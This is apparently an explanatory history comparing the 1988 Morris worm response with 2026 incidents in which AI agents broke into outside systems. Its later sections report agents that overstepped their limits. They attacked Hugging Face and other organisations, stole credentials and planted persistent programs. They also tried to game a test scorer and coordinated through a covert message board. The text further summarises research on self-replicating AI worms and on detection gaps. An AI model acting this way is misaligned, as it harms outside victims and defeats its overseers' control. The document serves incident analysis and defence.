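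Staff at almost every site had spent a lot of time dealing with reporters, so the participants wanted a single government contact for the press. MIT had used its own news office, which gathered the requests into one press conference, attended by about ten camera crews and 25 reporters. Eichin and Rochlis credit the office with keeping the press out of the programmers' way. The participants also asked for training, since many operators had not recognised the worm. In 1986, operators had refused to believe that a German hacker had broken into their systems, even when told.

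Two of the recommendations had weaker support. The participants thought that routine backups would have been "disastrous" because they would have copied the worm too. But the worm deleted its files and ran from memory, so a backup would have contained at most a few leftovers that no program would start. The participants also wanted a common set of tools for analysing such programs, but Eichin and Rochlis found tools less important than they had expected, because programmers had done most of the decompiling by hand with a disassembler and a processor manual.

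The two MIT men thought many of the suggestions sounded good but would probably achieve little. The law was another difficulty, because it made NIST responsible for the security of unclassified government systems and the National Security Agency responsible for classified ones, and the recommendations fell into both areas.

### Openness or coordination

Some of the people who had fought the worm feared that the government would restrict the network. Eichin and Rochlis warned the agencies that funded it against "knee-jerk reactions", because they believed open communication had been the main defence. They thought sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and everyone else. Every site that made quick progress in understanding the worm had the UNIX source code. Keeping such information secret would not have stopped Morris, who was an insider and had contributed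 to computer security. Spafford added that secrecy would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to fight one.

They also argued that each computer had to defend itself. The network had carried its traffic correctly, and the faults were in programs on the computers connected to it. Jeff Schiller, who managed MIT's campus network, drew a comparison with highways. Anybody can drive up to a house and break in, he said, but that is no reason to close the roads or put armed guards on the exit ramps.

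Eichin and Rochlis were probably too hard on the sites that disconnected. Their own university ran less risk than most by staying connected, and Livermore managed well while disconnected because it could get news by telephone. Their observation that universities did better than government and commercial sites is also hard to interpret, because Berkeley had written much of the software under attack and its success owed a lot to expertise as well as openness.

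The defenders of openness disagreed about whether a greater variety of computers would make the Internet safer. Spafford opposed making systems deliberately incompatible, while Eichin and Rochlis thought more variety was probably good, since most machines on the Internet had never been in danger. The events support both points, because variety limited the number of machines infected and shared code made those machines easier to repair.

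GAO drew a different lesson, partly from an account by the Defense Communications Agency. According to the agency, users who detected the worm did not know whom to tell or how. Nobody had a plan for such an emergency, so people improvised with telephones and fax machines. Users, network operators and vendors were also confused about who was responsible for protecting the networks.

GAO concluded that the Internet had developed enough to need a "focal point" for security. A body representing half a million users could, for instance, set a better policy on repairing software than sites and networks acting on their own.

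The Defense Communications Agency's record gives little support to the case for central control. The agency controlled the mailbridges but closed them more than six hours after the first alerts. It had the power to act but too little information. A central contact point might have supplied that information if its staff knew UNIX well enough to judge what callers told them.

Spafford agreed with part of each view. He defended openness but called the response "largely ad hoc" and wrote that people had duplicated one another's work and failed to get valuable information to sites that needed it. Many administrators learned of the worm from a newspaper or the television. Many sites got their information mainly from Usenet and his own mailing list, and he pointed out that such channels often depended on the Internet. GAO cited his findings when it argued for a focal point.

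Eichin and Rochlis also saw a need for some organisation. They asked whom to call at 3 am to reach the manager of Ohio State University's network, and how many people could find the number. They thought a central store of security fixes might be a good idea if vendors took part.

An up-to-date list of telephone numbers or a desk staffed at night would not reduce anyone's freedom. The harder disagreement was over whether a central body should only pass on information or also have the authority to set policy for sites that owned their computers and were used to deciding for themselves.

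### How much of the success was luck

The National Computer Security Center wrote that the worm was largely gone from the network within 48 hours, but GAO reported that some sites had still not reconnected their computers almost a month later. Responding also took a lot of work at sites that the worm had barely affected. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, for example, estimated that it spent 500 hours on the response.

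The Pentagon team was cautious about claiming success. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) said the department escaped a major catastrophe because of "a few talented people" and "the specific nature of this virus". At least five conditions made those people's work easier.

Most importantly, Morris had put no destructive instructions in the worm. Clifford Stoll told the post-mortem meeting that about 1,000 hosts were infected by 4 am on Thursday, almost two hours before Bostic sent out the first fix. A version that erased files on arrival could have done much of its damage by then, and the fix would not have recovered the lost files. Sites would have had to restore them from backups, if they had any. Spafford thought that Morris could easily have added such instructions, and that the absence of damage might have been an accident.

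The worm was also easy to notice, because Morris's check for existing copies worked so badly. The extra copies also slowed the worm's spread by overloading the network. The experts warned GAO that an improved version could have gone unnoticed for weeks. That may be a little pessimistic, because Berkeley's mail monitor and SRI's audit records had picked up unusual commands that a quieter worm would also have used. SRI was developing a program to detect intrusions automatically, and its researchers believed an enhanced prototype would have caught the sendmail attack. But few sites had anything like this, and many did not even keep enough records to tell when the worm had arrived or where it had come from.

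Morris could not add to the worm's four routes after he released it, so defenders had time to find and close them. Spafford notes that he could have written a fingerd attack for the Sun within hours, which would have exposed many more machines to that route. The worm's first stage could also fetch up to 20 files but used only three. Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that this led people to wonder whether Morris had planned a more extensive version.

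A new version of the worm could also have used the file-transfer flaw that intruders exploited in November and December to enter machines whose managers had repaired both sendmail and fingerd. Renaming the compiler would still have stopped this version, unless Morris had also changed how the worm assembled itself.

Defenders were also lucky that the worm attacked only one family of software. A worm that attacked several unrelated systems would have required a different group of experts for each, many of them working for vendors.

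Finally, there were few experts, many of them knew one another, and some happened to be together at the Berkeley workshop. Without such contacts, more sites would have been unable to tell which fixes to trust, as happened at Los Alamos.

The Internet was already outgrowing this arrangement. According to GAO, the number of hosts grew from about 20,000 in early 1987 to over 60,000 in early 1989. William Scherlis, who worked on the response at DARPA, later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the worm marked the point "when scale overtook trust".

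Better coordination could have made up for a shortage of personal contacts and brought in experts on other systems sooner, but it could not have recovered files that a destructive worm had erased before anyone noticed it.

### The Computer Emergency Response Team

Scherlis and his colleague Stephen Squires had spent about 72 hours answering questions and passing on fixes from DARPA. According to Claims Journal (2015), an insurance trade magazine, they agreed that they never wanted to do it again. Six days after the worm appeared, they recommended that DARPA's director create a "National Computer Infection Action Team" staffed around the clock.

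The National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams* credits an informal network of Internet users with managing and resolving the worm incident, and GAO reported that government personnel had played a small role. *Communications of the ACM* exaggerates when it writes that Scherlis and Squires led the response. Scherlis says only that the two of them helped others to check fixes and spread them across the network.

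DARPA took up the idea and established the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), but the sources disagree about why it acted when it did. Spafford writes that a break-in on 29 November prompted the decision. An intruder used the file-transfer flaw to enter a machine on MILNET, and the trail led back to a machine on ARPANET. Officials immediately cut the links between the two networks.

This closure was much quicker than the one on 3 November, but users did not know why it happened. The Defense Communications Agency tried to explain it as a "test", which added to two days of confusion and rumour. Administrators who believed the agency would have had no reason to look for the flaw on their own machines.

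DARPA had probably decided to create the team before this happened. On 14 November its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They agreed to start a response team at the institute, according to Claims Journal. GAO also dates CERT to mid-November.

The Pentagon mentions in its review that the institute was already starting work on a prototype centre for DARPA, which supports the earlier date. Fields and other officials approved the document by telephone on 18 November, 11 days before the break-in. The surviving copy is stamped 5 December, so somebody could have added the passage later, but the simpler explanation is that the plan already existed. The break-in may still have hurried the public announcement. Claims Journal dates the announcement to 6 December,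 while one copy of DARPA's press release (1988) is dated 13 December.

On the night of the announcement, the team received its first emergency call. A federal laboratory on the West Coast had discovered an intruder in its computers and needed help finding out how he was getting in. The work took 10 days.

CERT was small by design. DARPA wrote that no single organisation could keep enough expertise for every kind of computer and network, so the centre in Pittsburgh would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. GAO found that the centre had five people and over 100 specialists on call. In a June notice, DeHart (1989), who worked at the institute, wrote that the team's mission was to "supplement existing mechanisms" by which informally organised experts dealt with emergencies. In effect, DARPA had given this informal network a telephone number that someone would always answer. The team could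 make recommendations but had no authority over any site, and its officials knew they would have to earn the community's confidence before anyone acted on their advice.

Accounts differ on whom the team served. Spafford understood that it would handle emergencies on ARPANET and MILNET, and that it might not cover problems on other networks, including the National Science Foundation's. CERT's staff hoped that those networks would form their own teams. Spafford worried that separate teams would make the next response hard to coordinate and might even compete over critical information. DARPA and GAO, however, both describe CERT as serving research users across the whole Internet.

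The Pentagon team had wanted something more powerful, and the Department of Defense proposed a national centre with staff on duty day and night, direct access to senior decision-makers and procedures for recalling key people in an emergency. NIST and the National Computer Security Center would design it, using the Pittsburgh team as a model. Scherlis thought several teams would work better than one, because nobody would trust a single team "sufficiently". The Department of Energy began setting up its own team at Livermore in February 1989.

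The table compares the main recommendations of the post-mortem meeting with what GAO found in 1989.

| Recommendation | Position by June 1989 |
|---|---|
| Coordination centre | CERT working for research users, and a second centre being set up at Livermore |
| Emergency broadcasts by telephone | No telephone broadcasts reported, but NIST and the National Computer Security Center were each providing a computer for messages if Internet mail failed |
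| Response team arranged in advance | Over 100 specialists on call to CERT |
| Procedures for authenticating fixes | None reported |
| Legal protection for people who supply fixes | None reported |
| Training for system operators | No training programme reported, but written guidance in preparation |

An administrator who received a patch by email in the summer of 1989 apparently still had no standard way to check where it came from, but could now call CERT and ask.

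### What became of GAO's recommendation

GAO welcomed the new teams but wanted a body above them to coordinate their work and set security policy for the whole Internet. It recommended that the President's science adviser arrange for the agencies that funded research networks to form this group, with users, vendors and technical organisations involved. The group would later become part of the management of the faster national research network the government was planning.

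GAO acknowledged that no technical fix could remove all the Internet's weaknesses without making it less useful to researchers, and that no single management change would solve everything. Jack Brock of GAO told a congressional subcommittee in July 1989 that many computers on the Internet had become more secure since the worm. But he said the lack of central control over security "remains a problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*.

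The White House did not act on the recommendation, which GAO lists as "Closed – Not Implemented." GAO records that the science adviser's office did not intend to follow it. Any action the office took instead would depend on a bill to create a National Research and Education Network, which Congress had not yet acted on.

CERT could therefore advise sites in an emergency, but no one could require sites to install a patch or vendors to supply one. Spafford wrote in 2003 that people had argued after the worm over who was responsible for security and software updates, and that they were still debating some of the same issues.

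## 2026: how AI agents that broke into outside systems were noticed and stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Software gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result so that the model can write the next one. The model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and the most capable models run only on servers that their developer or a cloud company controls. An agent built on such a model is a hosted agent. Its commands usually run on a separate computer, often in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents described below were hosted, so their developers could switch them off, which Morris could not do with his worm.

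The table compares the two best-documented cases of 2026.

| Question | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's agents at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When did they break in? | 11–13 July | From April |
| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic, on checking its records in July |
| Who could stop them? | OpenAI completely, Hugging Face on its own systems | Anthropic completely, each victim on its own systems |
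| What were the main stopping measures? | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI began ending the runs on 19 July | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |
| How long before the developer knew? | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| When did the victims learn whose agents they were? | 20 July | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach |
| When did the public learn of it? | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July |

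### An attack from inside a test

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test on its own servers and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI described the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

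The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

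ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, some discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

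Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR, which had the transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

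On 10 July (all dates and times in this case are UTC), an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials that had leaked onto the internet. At 4:38 am on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server. By the early hours of Sunday, agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. They eventually downloaded four private collections of its source code.

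### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the software server, and on 26 May some of them used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop.

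The agents kept going, and on 4 July they overloaded the server and took it down. The next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. But the incident responders did not realise that agents had been using the old server as a message board, or why that mattered, although other staff had recognised the message board eight days earlier.

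Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight, less than 47 hours after the replacement server came online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems worse, since staff had correctly described much of the problem two weeks before the attack. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to suspend the whole test until it understood what the agents were doing with the server. Ending only the June run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July.

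OpenAI says a monitoring system it has since deployed, which checks the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it did not check this claim. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on one in June.

A change to OpenAI's rules may therefore matter more than the new monitor. In June, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

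### How the attack ended

The attack shrank before anyone is known to have acted against it. At about 1:30 am on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that something external ended the runs, but does not know what. It bases this on the fact that the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI's chronology mentions no decision to end the runs.

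Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. After the coordinators had gone, the remaining agents entered Hugging Face's private network and copied source code from it.

Hugging Face stopped the agents on Monday 13 July. It cancelled the credentials they were using. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had taken over a computer rented by a Modal customer and were attacking from it. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's record, in which the last action came at 2:14 pm, almost 58 hours after the first confidential information leaked.

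METR's transcripts confirm that the agents lost access that day. One agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another posted on the message board that a stolen credential no longer worked.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the break-in when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several suspicious signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests the weekend slowed the response, much as sites in 1988 lost hours while their staff slept.

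The company ended the attack on its own systems without knowing who was behind it. Three days after cutting the agents off, it still could not tell whether they ran on a hosted model or on openly released weights.

On Hugging Face's machines, the agents had also left small programs that checked a public page for new instructions every five seconds. The model itself stayed on OpenAI's servers, so if OpenAI had ended the runs on 11 July, no agent would have been left to write new instructions. But Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the programs.

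### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a talk by OpenAI, instead dates OpenAI's contact to 16 July.

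OpenAI's agents had meanwhile been attacking the company's own systems. At 12:03 pm on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the replacement server. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 pm, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. Three minutes before the shutdown began, agents solved the security challenge they were supposed to be working on.

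OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first saw that name. If it was before 17 July, the companies might have identified the source three days earlier by asking one more question in that day's conversation.

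OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Shutting down the research model itself took longer than ending the test. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been little used.

| Measure | Date | What it achieved |
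|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaced the software server and cancelled the agents' credentials | 5–6 July | Agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
| Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | 13 July | Ended the attack on Hugging Face, but not the attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | 19–20 July | Stopped the agents taking that test |
| OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes | 20 July | Closed the way out for other agents too |
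| OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights | 23–29 July | Kept anyone from starting new agents on it |

Most of what is known about events after 13 July comes from OpenAI. The company set the dates that METR could examine, and METR did not assess how OpenAI had detected or contained its agents. OpenAI paid the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, so that check was not independent. Hugging Face's records provide some independent evidence, because Hugging Face had already replaced credentials that OpenAI later found its agents had.

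METR's findings also have limits. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. It did not notice this happening, but it did catch the model making mistakes and describing other agents' behaviour too charitably.

### Anthropic and other cases

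OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own tests had been properly sealed off. Anthropic began reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, saw signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. On Friday it identified break-ins at three outside organisations. On Monday it notified the three organisations and Irregular, its partner in the tests.

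PBS reported that the earliest incidents dated from April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a secret hidden on another machine. According to Anthropic, they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which the Morris worm also exploited.

The victims were in a poor position to help themselves. Chan's Fortune article *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported that two of the three had not noticed anything. Anthropic reached only two of them, so the third may not have noticed either. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training, but an AI system wrote that summary, and it gives no dates for the halt.

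Australia's government waited even longer for news. An AI agent accessed the country's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face would have been in a similar position if it had relied on OpenAI to tell it about the attack. Because it noticed the attack itself, it could close its systems without knowing the source.

In a different kind of stop, a software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July test runs. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so they can block a change before it reaches users. This maintainer only had to judge the code, not find out who or what had written it.

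Google had a similar case involving its Gemini model in May. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but "incident" covers many kinds of misbehaviour, and perhaps only a few involved a break-in.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, this time in a training run. It stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was a much broader response than in July, when it first stopped a single test and then shut down one family of models.

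### Was power or knowledge scarcer?

In both of the well-documented cases, people lacked knowledge of the break-ins more than the means to stop them. Anthropic missed break-ins for up to three months, although it had the transcripts and could have stopped the tests at any time. Nobody had checked the transcripts, and once Anthropic did, it took only a day to identify the break-ins.

Different groups at OpenAI knew different parts of the story. One team had seen the message board in May and another had seen it in June, but the people leading the response in July did not know about it. Something similar happened on the Internet in 1988, when the group writing the patches had not read Edward Wang's explanation of the fingerd attack. But OpenAI was a single company with authority over every machine involved, so it did not need an outsider's permission to act.

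The agents' transcripts contained plenty of evidence of the attacks. Many agents wrote that attacking real companies was outside their task and then carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using the access it had stolen. Only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling a human. OpenAI had mostly monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for programming, and paid less attention to agents in research runs.

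OpenAI did not have complete power to stop its agents either. Its repairs of 5 and 6 July held for about two days, and it found the last version of the research model ten days after the alert of 19 July. The company is still developing tools that would let staff identify and halt every test of a given kind at once. It presumably lacked them in July, which may help explain why the first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert, though staff also needed time to work out what the alert meant.

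Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop them at their source or protect the next target, and it did not know whom to ask. In 1988, the University of Chicago at least knew that the attacks on it were coming from Cornell.

### How far victims and developers cooperated

Once the two companies knew they were investigating the same attack, they worked together. OpenAI also reported the flaws in its software server to JFrog, which makes the server, and helped test the fixes. It had reported the first of them on 6 July, two days after the server went down. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

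Before then, safeguards on commercial AI models had obstructed Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse the record of the attack, but the first models they tried refused because the record was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly released weights, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the record from leaving the company.

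OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Other companies may face the same refusals when they are first attacked, so Hugging Face advises them to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Outside investigators needed OpenAI's consent. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts and twice invited its team back to see more data, but could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to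 those conclusions except where the report indicates otherwise.

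## Which parts of the 1988 response would work on an AI agent

People stopped the worm in five steps: they noticed it, disconnected machines, warned one another, repaired the software and analyzed the worm's code. How well each step would work on an AI agent depends mostly on who controls the computers that run its model. OpenAI hosted the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it could switch them off. A dispersed agent runs from openly released or copied weights on machines with many owners, so nobody can switch off all its copies.

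| Step | Hosted agent | Dispersed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer has transcripts of everything the agent did, if somebody reads them | Each owner sees only what happens on their own machines |
| Disconnect | The developer can stop every copy | Each owner can stop the copies on their own machines |
| Warn | The victim has to find one company | The victim has to find every owner |
| Repair | Closes one route while the developer stops the agent | Closes one route while the agent looks for others |
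| Dissect | Transcripts show what the agent did, but the weights don't show what it will do | The same, but only for copies that somebody has captured |

### How close dispersed agents are

Most of the evidence on dispersed agents comes from tests on machines that researchers prepared for the purpose. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. But every machine had at least one common security weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall, so the test provides little evidence of what such a worm could do to well-defended machines.

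In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single instruction to an agent in Canada, which broke into a machine in the United States, copied its own weights there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. The researchers had rented the machines, put an easy flaw on each and pointed each copy to its next target, so the agents never had to search the Internet for a victim. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

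The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the same task. Their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously and noted that the improvement appeared only in "controlled, simplified environments".

The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how long a new ability stays under its developer's control. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be longer for breaking into computers. In July AISI put the leading open model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight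 models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap has changed since July.

If a hosted model can break into a well-run company today, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone with enough hardware can run a similar one. But an agent built on the best open model would probably find far fewer machines able to run it than the two self-copying agents did, because both used small models that fit on one graphics processor.

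### Noticing the agent and disconnecting machines

People noticed the worm because it overloaded the machines it infected. A more carefully written program might not overload machines, but a dispersed agent would leave other signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors and scanning of the network. But companies working with AI routinely move large models between machines. The agents in the tests also used several methods of transfer and set up each copy differently, so no single alarm would have caught them all. The worm that Guan and colleagues built produced a consistent pattern of traffic, but only because they chose not to hide it.

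Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the median company took 10 days to detect an intrusion. The worm in the 33-machine test reached half the network in about five days, and the experiment was over before day 10, so a company that took the median time would have noticed too late. However, the median covers intrusions of every kind, and some companies are much faster, such as Hugging Face, which cut off its attackers on the third day.

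The developer of a hosted agent has the best evidence. A 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), warned that detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A year later, Anthropic found break-ins in transcripts it had held for up to three months.

Disconnecting machines carries over well, because a site can do it without knowing what is attacking. A site might even be able to disconnect only some of its machines. In the 33-machine test, only machines with graphics processors could run the model, and copies of the worm on smaller machines had to send their questions to one of these. Unplugging a site's few machines with graphics processors would have left the other copies running but unable to plan anything. Two MIT students did something similar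 in 1988 when they unplugged only the UNIX machines. However, the site would have to find every machine running the model. Guan and colleagues stress that the AI worm had "no single point of control", because it used several such machines. A later version could also steal access to a commercial model and use that instead.

The paper's test network let every machine reach every other, which the paper calls a worst case. It recommends dividing networks into small sections so that a copy can reach only a few machines from wherever it starts. This would have helped the staff of MIT's Statistics Center in 1988, when each machine they cleaned caught the worm again from its neighbours.

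Restarting a computer would help less than it did in 1988. The worm existed only in memory, whereas an agent's weights are stored on disk in a large file, about 119 gigabytes for one of the models that Air and colleagues tested. Administrators would have to delete the file and find and remove anything set to start the program again.

### Warning other people

A victim of a hosted agent needs to warn only one company, but first has to find out which one. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after the attack ended to work this out.

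An identifier on an agent's connections or accounts, giving the responsible company's name and a contact, could shorten this delay. It might have worked in the Anthropic cases, where the company had no wish to hide. In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked partly through a computer belonging to another company's customer, so an identifier on OpenAI's own connections might not have carried over to the attack. Anyone who releases a dispersed agent on purpose would leave the identifier off. Identifiers would therefore help mainly with accidents at responsible companies, which the best-documented incidents of 2026 all were.

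Warnings about a dispersed agent have to reach everyone who owns a machine it is using or might use next. The channels for sending them are far better than in 1988, when an email could wait two days at a relay. But the worm could only slow the mail down, while an agent that had broken into a company's mail could read the warnings and change its plans, or send false warnings under a colleague's name. Participants in the 1988 post-mortem meeting wanted telephone lines in case the network failed. The risk that an agent will read or forge messages gives defenders a second reason to keep a separate channel, and a stronger reason to agree in advance how they will recognise one another.

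### Repairing the software

The Morris worm could spread only by the four routes built into it, but an agent can look for new ones. The worm in the 33-machine test examined each target, planned an attack for it and tried something else if that failed. Only 44% of its attempts succeeded, but other copies tried again with different plans. It also exploited three flaws disclosed after its model was trained, by reading the published warnings about them. GAO had described publishing a patch as the start of a race between intruders and managers, and an agent of this kind could enter that race within hours.

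Guan and colleagues write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws was always enough to interrupt its spread but no longer is. They are right that a single patch is not enough, but it was not enough in 1988 either. Livermore and Purdue both installed the first repair to sendmail and saw the worm return by another route. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe also depended on known flaws, poor settings and weak passwords. A machine without these weaknesses would probably have kept it out, as it would have kept out Morris's. Administrators now have more work, because they can no longer stop after closing four routes.

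A patch also leaves the agent running, which matters more than it did with the worm. Copies of the worm went on attacking until December 1988, but they could only repeat the same four attacks, which failed on any machine where those routes had been closed. An agent that failed today could try again when somebody published the next flaw. Defenders who had patched every known flaw would still have to find the agent and shut it down.

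Defenders would have AI to help them. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses, and companies already offer models that search code for flaws. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

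The events of 1988 support both points. Delangue's fits Berkeley, where a few programmers wrote repairs that worked on thousands of machines, and Papadatos's fits the customers who were still waiting for their vendors a month later. AI can speed up finding a flaw and writing a patch, but somebody still has to test the patch on the hospital's equipment and choose a time to install it. In 1988, those steps took longest at sites that could not write their own repairs.

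### Taking the agent apart

In 1988 programmers decompiled the worm and established that it contained no instruction to erase files later. Researchers cannot yet read the billions of numbers in an AI model's weights and rule out a particular future action.

An analyst could read some parts of a captured agent. The software that carries out the model's commands is an ordinary program, and in the four-country test each copy also received the original instruction in plain English. The analyst could therefore learn what the agent was told to do and which tools it had, but not every way it might go about the task.

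The alternative is to run the agent on an isolated network and watch it, as MIT did with its "virus net". A few hours of watching would reveal even less about an agent than about the worm, because the same model can choose a different approach on the next attempt. Somani and colleagues add that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The network would also have to be much better isolated than MIT's, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that the company had meant to seal.

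Fortunately, analysis was the step that mattered least to stopping the worm, since the main fixes came before anyone had finished it.

### What an agent cannot do without

Keith Bostic's advice to rename the compiler worked because it removed something the worm needed whichever way it broke into a machine. An agent that can invent new ways in still needs a model, a computer to run it on, accounts or credentials, and sometimes money. Defenders might be able to stop it by cutting off any one of these.

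| Need | Who can remove it | How the agent might get round this |
|---|---|---|
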